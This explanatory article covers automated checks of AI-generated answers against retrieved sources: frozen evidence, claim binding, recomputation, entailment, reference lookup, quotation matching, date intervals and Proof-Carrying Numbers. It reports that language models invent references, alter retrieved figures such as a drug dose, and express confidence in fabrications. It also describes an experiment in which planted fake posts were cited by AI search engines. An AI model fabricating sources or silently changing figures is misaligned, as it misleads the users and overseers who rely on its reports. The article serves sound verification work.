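# Checking AI answers against their retrieved sources: recomputation and textual entailment

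## Claims, captured evidence and two kinds of check

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that a search component has just fetched, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. AI search engines and research assistants work this way, and their answers usually include citations so that readers can check them. Checking by hand means opening each page, finding the passage and comparing it with the sentence in the answer, which can easily take longer than reading the answer.

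Developers have automated the comparison in two ways. If a claim states something exact, such as a number, date, quotation or identifier, ordinary code can look it up in the source or recalculate it. If the claim is a paraphrase or a conclusion, a trained model has to judge whether the source passage entails it, meaning that a reader who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Both checks need a fixed copy of the evidence and a record of which part of it each claim depends on.

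### From question to claims

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes the process in steps. A user asks a question q. A retriever returns passages r₁ to rₖ, and a language model, the generator, reads them and writes an answer a. A claim extractor, often a second language model, then splits a into atomic claims c₁ to cₘ, each stating one fact. Any step can fail. For example, the retriever can miss the one page that matters, or the generator can add a detail from its training that none of the passages contains.

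A reader cannot spot that detail from the wording. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and they reported the most confidence in plausible inventions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones, self-reported confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36. Current models are well ahead of those tested, so the figures may not apply to them. The paper also proves that, under stated assumptions and regardless of model size, a supervisor who sees only the output text cannot reliably tell a grounded answer from a good fabrication. In the paper's example, a model is asked what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in 2021 about mitochondrial decay, and a fluent reply looks the same whether or not Yamamoto exists. For systems that retrieve documents, the proof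 also assumes that verification takes more resources than the supervisor has. Attaching a stored passage to each claim weakens that assumption, because comparing a sentence with a paragraph takes few resources.

### Freezing the evidence

The live web is a poor reference for checking AI answers, partly because retrieval returns different results on different runs. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same queries to three AI search engines daily for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sources kept changing even though the pages themselves were largely stable.

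Over longer periods, the pages themselves also disappear. In October 2026, Zhang refetched the sources behind 6,156 claim–source pairs from ExpertQA, a 2023 dataset of expert-verified answers (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026). Of these pairs, 40.5% still led to a live page with usable content, 11.0% were dead, 36.4% failed in some other way, such as a block or a timeout, and the rest loaded a page without the content. Some pages were blocked because Zhang used an automated client, and a person with a browser would reach more of them. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* found that a quarter of the webpages it sampled from 2013 to 2023 were gone by October 2023, counting only definite error codes.

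Changed pages are harder to count than missing ones, and the count depends on what qualifies as a change. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) compared archived and live text and found that the content had changed for over 75% of the web references they could test in scholarly articles. Zhang looked only at usable pages that had once supported a claim and found that 5.8% no longer did. Most edits therefore probably don't affect whether a page supports a given claim, but a tiny edit can make the page contradict it. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced *VitaminC*, a benchmark of such cases. Annotators took an edit to a Wikipedia sentence and wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new version supports and the old one refutes. In an example that Jenkins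 and Cardei use, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of the paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, and a link to the article does not show which revision the answer relied on.

The remedy is to save the passages when the system writes the answer and to run all later checks against the saved copies, which form the provenance set. A cryptographic hash identifies each copy. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and for practical purposes no two different files produce the same 64. Anyone who has the hash can confirm that their copy is the one the system used. *Assay* (2026), a system for tracking claims about software, stores the hashes of the relevant code with each claim and marks the claim stale as soon as one of them changes. Applied to webpages, that rule would mark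 too many claims stale, because a new advertisement changes the hash just as a corrected figure does. A changed webpage hash is therefore a reason to check the claim again rather than to mark it stale. Benchmark builders freeze evidence for similar reasons. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced live search with a fixed corpus that people had verified, and *LongSearchEval* (2026) keeps page excerpts because a later visit to the same address produces a new observation.

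A frozen copy is useful only if it captured the page's content. Web servers return the status code 200 for success, but by Zhang's automatic labels, 20.9% of the pages that a simple fetcher received with that code lacked the main content. The fetcher had received things such as login walls, bot checks and empty page frames. A reviewed sample suggests the labels somewhat overstate the share. Three simple tests together caught 86% of the unusable responses, with false alarms near 5%. They flag any response that has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects from a deep link to the homepage, or resembles what the site returns for a made-up address.

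The system then has to turn the page into plain text, which loses more evidence. *Tessera* (2026) traced quoted evidence from source pages to the stored chunks that a retriever searches. Extraction lost 1% of the quoted paragraph fragments but 16% of table cells and 44% of table captions. Numbers are often in tables, so these losses make them harder to check. This is a reason to keep the original file alongside the extracted text.

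### Splitting the answer and binding the pieces

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize for physics in 1921. A splitter cuts the sentence at "and" to make two claims, but the second begins with "He". A repair step replaces "He" with Einstein's name so that each claim can be checked separately. More generally, *PaperTrail* (2026) instructs its extraction model to write claims that each make one assertion that evidence could confirm or refute, stay faithful to the original text, and make sense in isolation.

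The last requirement is stricter than it looks. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standalone proposition as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "He was 25 years old" fails. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it leaves out when he was 25. It passes if it adds that this was his age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

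Splitting claims too little lets errors through. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the verifier repeatedly accepted compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, argue that splitting also introduces errors and produces units that do not match how people read, so they link whole sentences of the answer to sentences of the source. This suits a tool that shows evidence to a human reader, but an automatic verdict on a sentence with two facts is hard to interpret when only one of them holds.

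Each claim then needs a binding, the recorded link from the claim to the source spans meant to support it. A source span is an exact stretch of a captured document, identified by the document, a start position and an end position. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its citations feature, the cited text "The sky is blue." has document index 0, start 20 and end 36. Anthropic counts characters from zero and excludes the end position, so the span is 16 characters long, the same length as the sentence. Code can extract those characters and confirm that they match the cited text. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, did this at scale, linking each piece of evidence to a page, a numbered revision and character offsets in a dated copy of Wikipedia. In a sample of a million items, 99.63% could be found again exactly.

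Some claims have no binding, and designers disagree about how to handle them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares a strict mode, which uses only the spans a system declared, with a lenient mode, which first tries to recover missing spans. In the strict mode, a system that declares no spans automatically has an unsupported rate of 100%, whether or not the sources support its claims.

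### Two checks and three verdicts

Recomputation starts by extracting values x₁ to xₙ from the bound spans. It applies a formula f to them and compares the result with the value v in the claim. The claim passes if

|f(x₁, …, xₙ) − v| ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. For a copied figure f does nothing and the check reduces to a lookup. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, a system for checking figures against company filings, set τ at half a unit in the last reported place, so a percentage given to one decimal may be off by 0.05 points.

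*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives a real case in which an automated research system writes that its accuracy score rose from 0.306 to 0.391, an improvement of 27.8%. The system's quality report checks such figures against the experimental data. Here, (0.391 − 0.306) / 0.306 gives 27.78%, so the claim passes. But both scores are already rounded, and the unrounded values could give anything from 27.4% to 28.2%. A strict tolerance on rounded inputs therefore produces false rejects. An author who correctly calculated 28.0% from the unrounded values would fail at a tolerance of 0.05.

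Checking a claim's arithmetic is easier than deciding what background knowledge the checker may assume. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader needs background knowledge to know that these three films make up the trilogy, because the passage does not say so.

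An entailment checker uses a model's judgement instead of a formula. The model reads the text E of the bound spans together with the claim c and returns a score s(E, c) between 0 and 1. The claim passes if s(E, c) ≥ θ for some threshold θ. The model may be a small classifier trained on pairs of sentences or a large language model with a prompt. E may contain one span, or several that support the claim only when taken together. One commercial version, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, takes an answer, a list of facts and a citation threshold that the customer sets. According to Google Cloud, the overall score rises with the fraction of claims that the facts support. A long answer can therefore score high even if one of its claims is unsupported.

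The choice of the threshold θ is partly a matter of taste. Jenkins and Cardei use 0.7 in a simple baseline, but they also offer a more principled method. They take claims with known supporting passages, record the score of each claim's best supporting passage, and set the threshold so that, say, 90% of those scores clear it. If new claims resemble the calibration claims and a supporting passage is in the pool, at least one supporting passage will clear the threshold at least 90% of the time. This limits how often the checker misses real support, but not how often an irrelevant passage also clears the threshold. When they moved to a different dataset, coverage fell short of the target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

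Entailment models can read numbers, but they miss some errors that subtraction in code always catches when it has extracted the right two values. Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested this in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* by altering true claims, for instance changing an unemployment rate of 3.5% to "six percent", while leaving the evidence unchanged. GPT-5.4 Pro missed about one in seven claims altered in this way. An 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on such alterations missed about one in 27.

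Each check needs three verdicts, because some claims cannot be settled as pass or fail. A claim is supported if the check ran and the claim passed, and unsupported if the check had the evidence it needed and the claim failed. It is unresolved if the checker abstains, either because a value, span or formula is missing (for example, a formula needs a figure that the provenance set lacks) or because the entailment score is too close to the threshold to be reliable. To handle close scores, the entailment check uses a second, lower threshold and abstains when the score falls between the two.

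Systems draw these lines differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Jenkins and Cardei score both support and contradiction and abstain when neither score clears its threshold, so a claim that the passages don't address is left unresolved. A checker that scores only support would reject that claim, just as it would reject one that the passages contradict. Chu and colleagues found that this difference affects how well readers spot contradictions. In their study of 30 readers, those who saw only supporting sentences found 23.4% of the contradictions, no better than readers with ordinary document-level citations, while marking the contradicting sentences raised the figure to 51.9%.

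### An invented example

Suppose a provenance set contains one document, a trial report with this passage: "The trial enrolled 412 patients. Of these, 103 withdrew, most of them citing travel." An AI system reads the report and makes several claims.

*412 patients enrolled.* The value is in the span. Code finds 412, compares it with 412 and returns supported.

An answer claims that a quarter of the patients withdrew. No span contains the word "quarter" or the figure 25%, so the checker extracts the number of withdrawals (103) and the number of patients (412), divides, and gets 0.25. If 110 patients had withdrawn, the share would be 26.7%, and the verdict would depend on how much tolerance "a quarter" is given. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the claim would fail, although many readers would accept it.

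*Travel was the usual reason for withdrawing.* Recomputation would have to abstain, because the passage gives no count of the patients who cited travel. An entailment checker should accept the claim, since "most of them citing travel" is close to a paraphrase of it. A strict reader could object that the passage gives only the reasons patients stated, so a careful system would write "the usual stated reason".

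The claim *Side effects drove the withdrawals* is unsupported, because the passage does not mention side effects and a reader who accepts it has no reason to accept the claim. The passage does not strictly rule out side effects, since a patient might cite travel to avoid a longer conversation.

The formula for the claim *Fewer patients withdrew than in the previous trial* compares two numbers, and the one from the previous trial is missing. The claim stays unresolved until someone adds that trial's report to the provenance set.

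### Attribution and truth

All these verdicts concern attribution, which is whether the cited evidence supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues call a statement s attributable to passages P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". They do not judge whether s is true, and they leave source quality to a separate evaluation.

A claim can be false but supported, or true but unsupported. If a typist at the invented trial swapped two digits and the real enrolment was 421, the claim that 412 patients enrolled would be false but still fully supported. If a later audit showed that side effects did cause the withdrawals, the claim about side effects would be true but unsupported until someone added the audit to the provenance set and ran the checker again.

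False sources are a practical problem. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers published posts about a made-up concept and a made-up product, and AI search engines cited them. The chatbot Doubao kept citing the made-up concept for several days after the researchers had deleted everything. An answer that repeated those posts faithfully would pass an entailment check with a high score. A captured copy of a false page is still false, but an investigator can examine it after the original is gone.

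| Type of claim | Example from the invented trial | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied number, date, quotation or identifier | 412 patients enrolled | Lookup in the bound span |
| Figure derived from other figures | A quarter withdrew | Recomputation with a stated formula and tolerance |
| Paraphrase or summary in words | Travel was the usual reason | Entailment |
| Cause or interpretation | Side effects drove the withdrawals | Entailment; unsupported unless the spans back it |
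| Claim that needs evidence outside the set | Fewer withdrew than in the previous trial | None yet; unresolved |

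## References, quotations and dates: what lookup and text matching can settle

Language models often invent sources, and no checker can compare a claim with a source that does not exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model, and was 35.3% across the five models released in 2026. Current research assistants probably invent fewer sources, because stronger models have come out since and a model that can search does not have to rely on memory.

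Some invented references reach print. Topaz's group audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references from four large paper collections and also found a sharp rise (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026).

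A reference consists of a title, a list of authors, a year and sometimes an identifier. Public registries record the correct values, so code can look them up and check each field exactly.

### Looking up a reference

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One of them lists five authors, starting with Alex Wang, the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", the year 2021 and the preprint identifier arXiv:2107.13586. A lookup would compare these details with the arXiv record for that identifier.

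1. *Parse.* Code splits the reference into title, authors, year and identifier. The identifier has the right form: two digits for the year, two for the month and a five-digit serial number.
2. *Resolve.* Code asks arXiv for the record with that number and receives one.
3. *Compare.* The year agrees, because 2107 stands for July 2021. The title and the authors in the record are completely different.
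4. *Search by title.* The reference might still describe a real paper and merely give the wrong number, so code looks for the title in bibliographic indexes. GPTZero, the detection company that flagged this reference, could not find the paper.

A checker that stopped after the second step would have passed the reference. arXiv and PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, number their records in sequence, so a made-up number of the right length often belongs to a real paper. Ansari counted the use of another paper's identifier as the main flaw in four of the 100 references and a secondary flaw in 29. Topaz and colleagues also found this error in references to real papers. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

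Identifiers are also a poor starting point because models often get them wrong and many references have none. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models citing real papers are most accurate on the title and least accurate on the DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for a paper. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found neither a DOI nor an arXiv number in the vast majority of the citations it examined in conference proceedings. The title search therefore matters most, and its result has to be kept separate from that of the identifier lookup.

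| Identifier | Title search | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves to the cited paper | Found | The paper exists; compare authors, journal and year |
| Resolves to another paper | Found | Real paper, wrong identifier |
| Resolves to another paper | Not found | Probably invented, with a borrowed identifier |
| Missing or does not resolve | Found | Real paper; add the right identifier |
| Missing or does not resolve | Not found | Invented, unindexed or garbled; needs a closer look |

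A test for identical text is not enough to compare titles, because models and typesetters make small changes. Topaz and colleagues ignored case and punctuation and then computed a similarity ratio, 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both titles. A paper with a ratio of at least 0.90 became a candidate. For example, the invented titles "Statin use and stroke risk in men" and "Statin use and stroke risk in women" have 33 matching characters and a combined length of 68, so their ratio is 66/68, or 0.97, although the papers would report on different people. The researchers therefore reviewed every candidate by hand. *MagTrace* (2026), a project on the literature about magnetic materials, leaves a citation unscored when the closest title is too similar to reject but too different to accept. This happened with 41 of 589 citations in one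 experiment.

A checker needs to compare the author list separately from the journal and year. Topaz and colleagues accepted a list only if its names matched the start of the true list, in order, on surname and first initial. Among references that named a real paper with a working identifier, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Usually the model had kept the first author and invented the others. A checker that compares only the first author would miss nearly all of these errors.

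A failed lookup does not prove that a reference is invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references in AI survey papers that an automated check had failed to verify, and found that 78.5% were real papers whose text was garbled when extracted from the PDF. Only 5.1% were pure inventions. In 29 cases the extracted DOI stopped at "10.48550/ar", so it could not resolve even if the printed one would have. A dead web address may likewise be real or invented, and Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, decide which by checking whether the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, ever saved the page.

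### CiteAudit

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that automates this lookup, along with two test sets for measuring how well a checker catches invented references. One set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 invented ones from real manuscripts. The other has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes, which the researchers made by changing the title in 1,000 real references, the authors in another 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in 500. Because the sets are designed to test checkers, their proportions don't measure how often models invent references.

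The system extracts a reference from a PDF and accepts it at once if its similarity to an already verified reference exceeds 0.92. Otherwise it searches the web and, if that finds no match, scholarly databases. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compares the reference with the search results under written rules. Every word of an academic title must match, although case, punctuation, spacing and hyphens may differ. Authors may appear in any order or with initials, and the year may be off by two, since a preprint often comes out before the journal version.

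| Checker | Altered references: fakes caught | Altered references: genuine ones flagged | Real manuscripts: fakes caught | Real manuscripts: genuine ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

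CiteAudit's system did best on both sets, but its false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where fakes are rarer than the 14% in the second set. If ten references in a thousand were fake, then at the rates in the table the system would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 51 genuine references. A person should therefore check any flagged reference before it is rejected.

Two details of the design could also let fake references through. A fake that changes one word of an already verified reference might exceed the 0.92 similarity threshold and skip the search. The system's formula also requires the identifier to match, but the published prompt for the final comparison lists only the title, authors, venue and year, so a reference with a real title and another paper's DOI could pass.

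### Matching a quotation

Quotations are easier to check than references because the evidence is a single captured text, which code can search in full. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete three-part matching rule for the Tribunal, a system in which models propose findings and code checks the quotations behind them.

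1. Replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with their plain forms, and reduce every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space.
2. Require the whole quotation to occur as one contiguous span in the passage it cites.
3. Reject any quotation with fewer than two words or fewer than eight characters.

The first part prevents false rejects, since a model may type a straight apostrophe where the webpage has a curly one. Code should apply it to both the quotation and the passage. The code should also keep a map back to the original positions, because removing spaces shifts every later character and the binding has to point to the untouched copy.

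Requiring one contiguous span stops a model from joining words from different parts of a passage into a quotation. The invented trial report in the previous section reads "The trial enrolled 412 patients. Of these, 103 withdrew, most of them citing travel." The quotation "103 withdrew, most of them" passes, but "412 patients withdrew" fails, although all three words are in the passage. The minimum length excludes fragments such as "of the", which match almost any page, but still allows "according to".

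The rule can still reject genuine quotations. If a PDF breaks "withdrew" across two lines, the extracted text may read "with- drew", and the match fails. A developer could delete hyphens before matching, but then "re-sign" would match "resign", which means nearly the opposite. Each extra normalisation prevents some false rejections but may also let through some false matches.

A successful match shows that the words are in the passage, but not how the passage uses them. For example, Pavlíček and colleagues explain that a certificate, the Tribunal's record of a decided verdict, "is not a proof that the verdict is true". An answer could describe a certificate as "a proof that the verdict is true". Those seven words appear consecutively in the paper, so the quotation passes the paper's own rule even though it reverses the meaning.

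Leaving a condition out of a quotation can mislead just as badly. Topaz and colleagues write that "Claude Opus 4.8 recorded the lowest fabrication rate". An answer could quote those words exactly but omit the rest of the sentence, where they explain that the rate counts all responses and that the model declined about half of its prompts. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of its references, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented about 13%.

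Showing the full sentence around a quotation would expose both cuts. A checker could also flag any quotation that omits "not", "unless", "only" or "while" from its source sentence. Neither measure helps if the qualification comes in the next sentence. An entailment checker or a reader has to decide whether a qualification changes the claim.

### What a returned citation guarantees

Anthropic's citations feature avoids some of these problems by working in whole sentences. The API, through which developers' programs use Claude, divides a plain-text document into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Anthropic explains that Claude outputs each citation in a standard format, which software converts into a location and the cited text. Because the software copies that text from the document, Claude cannot misquote it. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation of May 2026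 therefore guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents".

For plain text, the API returns a character range, which shows that the cited words appear at that place in a document the developer sent. For PDFs, it returns page numbers instead, so a developer who wants the exact location must search the page for the cited text.

The range does not show that the cited sentence supports the claim, or that the sentence after it in the source doesn't change its meaning. It also doesn't cover quotations that Claude writes into the answer itself, which still need the matching rule. Some claims may have no citation. When a developer asks for a list of fields with a source for each, Anthropic advises checking that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither.

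### Dates as intervals

Matching text is not enough to check dates, because the same date can be written in several ways and some formats are ambiguous. "5 March 2026" and "March 5, 2026" are the same day, but "05/03/2026" means 5 March in Britain and 3 May in the United States. Code can convert the first two to 2026-03-05. It can convert the third only if something indicates which convention the document uses, and should otherwise abstain.

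Many dates also cover more than a day, so it helps to store each one as an interval with a first and a last day. "March 2026" becomes 1 March to 31 March 2026. What the checker should do with two intervals depends on the claim:

- If the claim is about an event, the source supports it when the source's interval lies wholly inside the claim's, and contradicts it when the two do not overlap. A partial overlap leaves the claim unresolved.
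- If the claim gives a total or a rate for a period, the two intervals must be the same. Otherwise the claim stays unresolved, because a figure for one period neither confirms nor refutes a figure for another.

Pavlíček and colleagues similarly tell the judging model that two different birth dates for one person can contradict each other, but that a measurement from another year does not by itself refute a claim about this year.

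Fiscal years show why the comparison is necessary. The US government's fiscal year 2025 ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. Suppose a report says that an agency spent $40 million in fiscal year 2025, and an AI answer says that it spent $40 million in 2025. The amount and the year both match as text, but the periods differ:

| | First day | Last day | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: 2025 | 1 January 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 365 |
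| Source: fiscal year 2025 | 1 October 2024 | 30 September 2025 | 365 |
| Overlap | 1 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 273 |

The fiscal year and the calendar year each contain 92 days that the other lacks, so the claim is unresolved. The report would support the answer if the word "fiscal" were added. A claim that an office opened in 2025 would also be unresolved if the report said it opened in fiscal year 2025, because it might have opened in November 2024.

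A checker needs an article's publication date to interpret relative dates. "Last year" in an article from 7 January 2026 means 2025, regardless of when a system captured the page. "Over the last year" may instead mean the twelve months before publication. The publication date is often missing from the article's text, and developers pass it to the model separately. In Anthropic's API, Claude can read such details in a document's title and context fields but cannot cite them. The provenance set should therefore record the publication date as separate evidence. If the date is unknown, the checker has to abstain.

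An answer may also use a source's publication date in place of the date that a claim is about. Retraction Watch published its article on 7 May 2026, but the figure of one in 277 covers the first seven weeks of the year, or 1 January to 18 February if the weeks start on New Year's Day. An answer that gives the figure as the rate for May makes this error. The article's headline gives the figure for "2026", although it covers only 49 days. A strict interval check would leave the headline unresolved, but many readers would accept it as shorthand.

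Strict rules can block sound findings. In the Tribunal, code requires all figures in a numerical comparison to have the same period, and the quotation for each figure must name that year and no other. "The plant opened in 2019 and made 40,000 cars in 2024" therefore cannot support a figure for 2024, though the shorter "made 40,000 cars in 2024" can. Pavlíček and colleagues report that their rules on inference blocked between 6% and 15% of proposed findings, depending on the models used, and that the rule on periods was the most common reason. Some of the blocked findings may well have been sound.

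### Exact checks on exact questions

A language model could answer all of these questions, and CiteAudit and *CiteCheck* (2026), another detector of invented references, both use one for the final comparison. A reason to use code wherever possible is that a quotation is either in the captured text or not, and asking a model adds a chance of error. Code also returns the same verdict every time, and a developer can trace a wrong verdict to a rule and change that rule. A second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models with similar training may make the same mistake.

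CiteAudit's results give this argument some support. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the genuine references in one test set but almost half of them in the other. Shi and colleagues examined such failures and found that models told to search for evidence did not reliably do so. Newer models may be more consistent, but a saved lookup would still be easier to audit.

The main difficulty is that few of these checks are exact at every step. Code compares whatever text it receives, including any extraction errors, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* traced most of the alarms it examined to bad PDF extraction. Deciding whether two similar titles refer to the same paper sometimes takes judgement, which is why Topaz and colleagues reviewed matches by hand. Code can fetch the record, match the quotation and compare the intervals, while a model or a person decides the close cases.

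Fixed rules do much worse on inexact questions, such as whether a source is trustworthy. Ancestor scores each citation by starting at 100 points and subtracting penalties for the source's age, web domain and suspicious wording, then rejects citations that fall below a threshold. In a simulation with 100 random draws from a pool of 50 genuine and 50 fabricated or conspiratorial entries, about 52 draws were fabricated. Ancestor rejected 19 of these and no genuine entries, but it accepted 33 fabricated ones, including health claims that avoided the wording it penalizes.

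The simulation was small and artificial. Its author wrote the fabricated entries by hand, and they differed from the genuine ones in age, which the scoring penalised. More importantly, Ancestor never looked up an identifier or searched for a title, so its misses are not evidence against those checks. A lookup would probably have caught the entries that named nonexistent papers, but it would have passed a real webpage that promotes a conspiracy theory.

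## Proof-Carrying Numbers: checking a copied figure before it is shown

Copied figures are harder to match than quotations, because a writer can round 5.692% to 5.7% without misreporting the source. Models also change figures they have just retrieved, and a citation beside the number does not reveal the change. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to a different value.

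Solatorio works at the World Bank, which publishes statistics on most countries, and designed PCN for AI systems that answer from databases of official statistics. The model writes the numbers, but only the code that displays the answer can mark them as verified.

### From record to check mark

Suppose a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024.

1. *Retrieve.* The model queries a data server, which returns a structured record with its own identifier.
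2. *Tag.* The model writes its answer. Its instructions tell it to enclose every number from the data in a tag that carries the record's identifier.
3. *Check.* The display code finds the record with that identifier in its own copy of the retrieved data and compares the record's value with the number in the tag.
4. *Mark.* If the two match under a stated policy, the display code adds a check mark. If they don't, it adds a warning.

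Solatorio calls each record a "claim", although it serves as evidence. It has seven fields:

⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

In the Philippine example, the identifier is clm_7ef6, the indicator is GDP growth, the entity is PHL, the time is 2024, the reference value v\* is 5.7 and the unit u is per cent. The last field, m, holds metadata such as the dataset's version. The retrieved records form the provenance set, and the tag is the binding.

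A number has one of three states. A tagged number is Verified if it passes the check and Flagged if it fails. A number without a tag is Bare and appears as unmarked text.

PCN builds on the idea behind SymGen, which Hennigen, Shen and colleagues presented in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2024). In SymGen, the model includes references to the underlying data in its text, so that a reader can see where a value came from. Solatorio objects that a reference can be well formed while the number beside it is invented. Software could avoid this by filling in the value itself, much as Anthropic's software copies cited text. But then the Philippine figure would appear as 5.69201612823412, its value in the World Bank's database, unless someone also wrote formatting rules. PCN instead lets the model choose the wording and checks the result.

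### Four matching rules

The policy specifies which rules may be used to accept a number. In each rule, v̂ is the displayed number after conversion to the record's unit.

- **Exact:** v̂ = v\*. In one of the paper's screenshots, the model writes 5.69 for 5.69201612823412 and gets a warning.
- **Rounded:** round_d(v̂) = round_d(v\*), where d is the number of decimal places. With d = 0, a displayed 6 matches 5.7.
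- **Alias:** v̂ × s = v\* for some approved scale s, such as a thousand. "2.4 million" matches a record of 2,400,000 if a million is on the list.
- **Tolerance with a qualifier:** |v̂ − v\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v\*|), and the tagged text includes a word such as "about". With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 5%, the margin around 5.7 is 0.285, so "about 5.5" passes and "about 6" fails.

Solatorio suggests requiring exact equality for drug doses, a match to one decimal place for economic growth, and a match within a tolerance for journalism. A number passes if it satisfies any rule in the policy.

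The rounding rule is flawed because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. With d = 0, a displayed 6.4 matches a true 5.7, since both round to 6. The error can approach a full unit, as when 6.49 passes for 5.5. The rule also rejects some correctly rounded figures. If the record is 5.49 and the model writes 5.5, the check fails because the displayed number rounds to 6 and the record to 5.

Rounding only the record would reject 6.4, because the record would round to 6. It would also reject 5.7 for a record of exactly 5.7, since only the whole number would then pass. A better rule would round the record to the same number of decimal places as the displayed number. The policy would set only the minimum number of decimals. Apart from ties, this is equivalent to VeriFin's tolerance of half a unit in the last reported place.

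| Record | Displayed | Round both, as in the paper | Round only the record | Round the record to the decimals displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5.7 | 6.0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5.7 | 6.4 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5.7 | 5.7 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5.49 | 5.5 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The alias rule has a similar gap. It checks whether some approved scale makes the numbers equal, but not whether the text uses that scale. If the approved scales include both thousand and million, "2.4 thousand" can be accepted as 2,400,000. Yet the rule rejects ordinary rounding, such as "361.8 billion" for the 2020 Philippine GDP of 361,751,145,451.597 dollars in the paper's sample prompt. A tolerance would accept the rounded figure, but only if the text included a word like "about".

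Near zero, the fixed margin δ sets the tolerance instead of the percentage, so a figure with the wrong sign can pass. With the settings above, "about −0.04%" would pass when the recorded growth is 0.05%, which turns slow growth into a contraction. A developer could add a rule that the signs must match.

### What the theorems prove

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. They follow almost directly from how the verifier works, and they are narrower than their names suggest.

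*Soundness* means that if the verifier labels a number Verified, at least one retrieved record matches it under the policy. Solatorio concludes that no fabricated value can earn the label, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because an invented 6.4 can earn it if the rounding rule matches it to a retrieved record. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the matching record is the one in the tag, although the paper's sample code does look up that record.

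*Fail-closed* means that a number stays unverified if it has no valid tag, refers to a record that doesn't exist, or fails the policy. The system still shows these numbers, but without a mark, so the protection depends on readers noticing that the mark is missing. A companion result, completeness, is that a number with a valid tag always gets its mark if it passes the policy.

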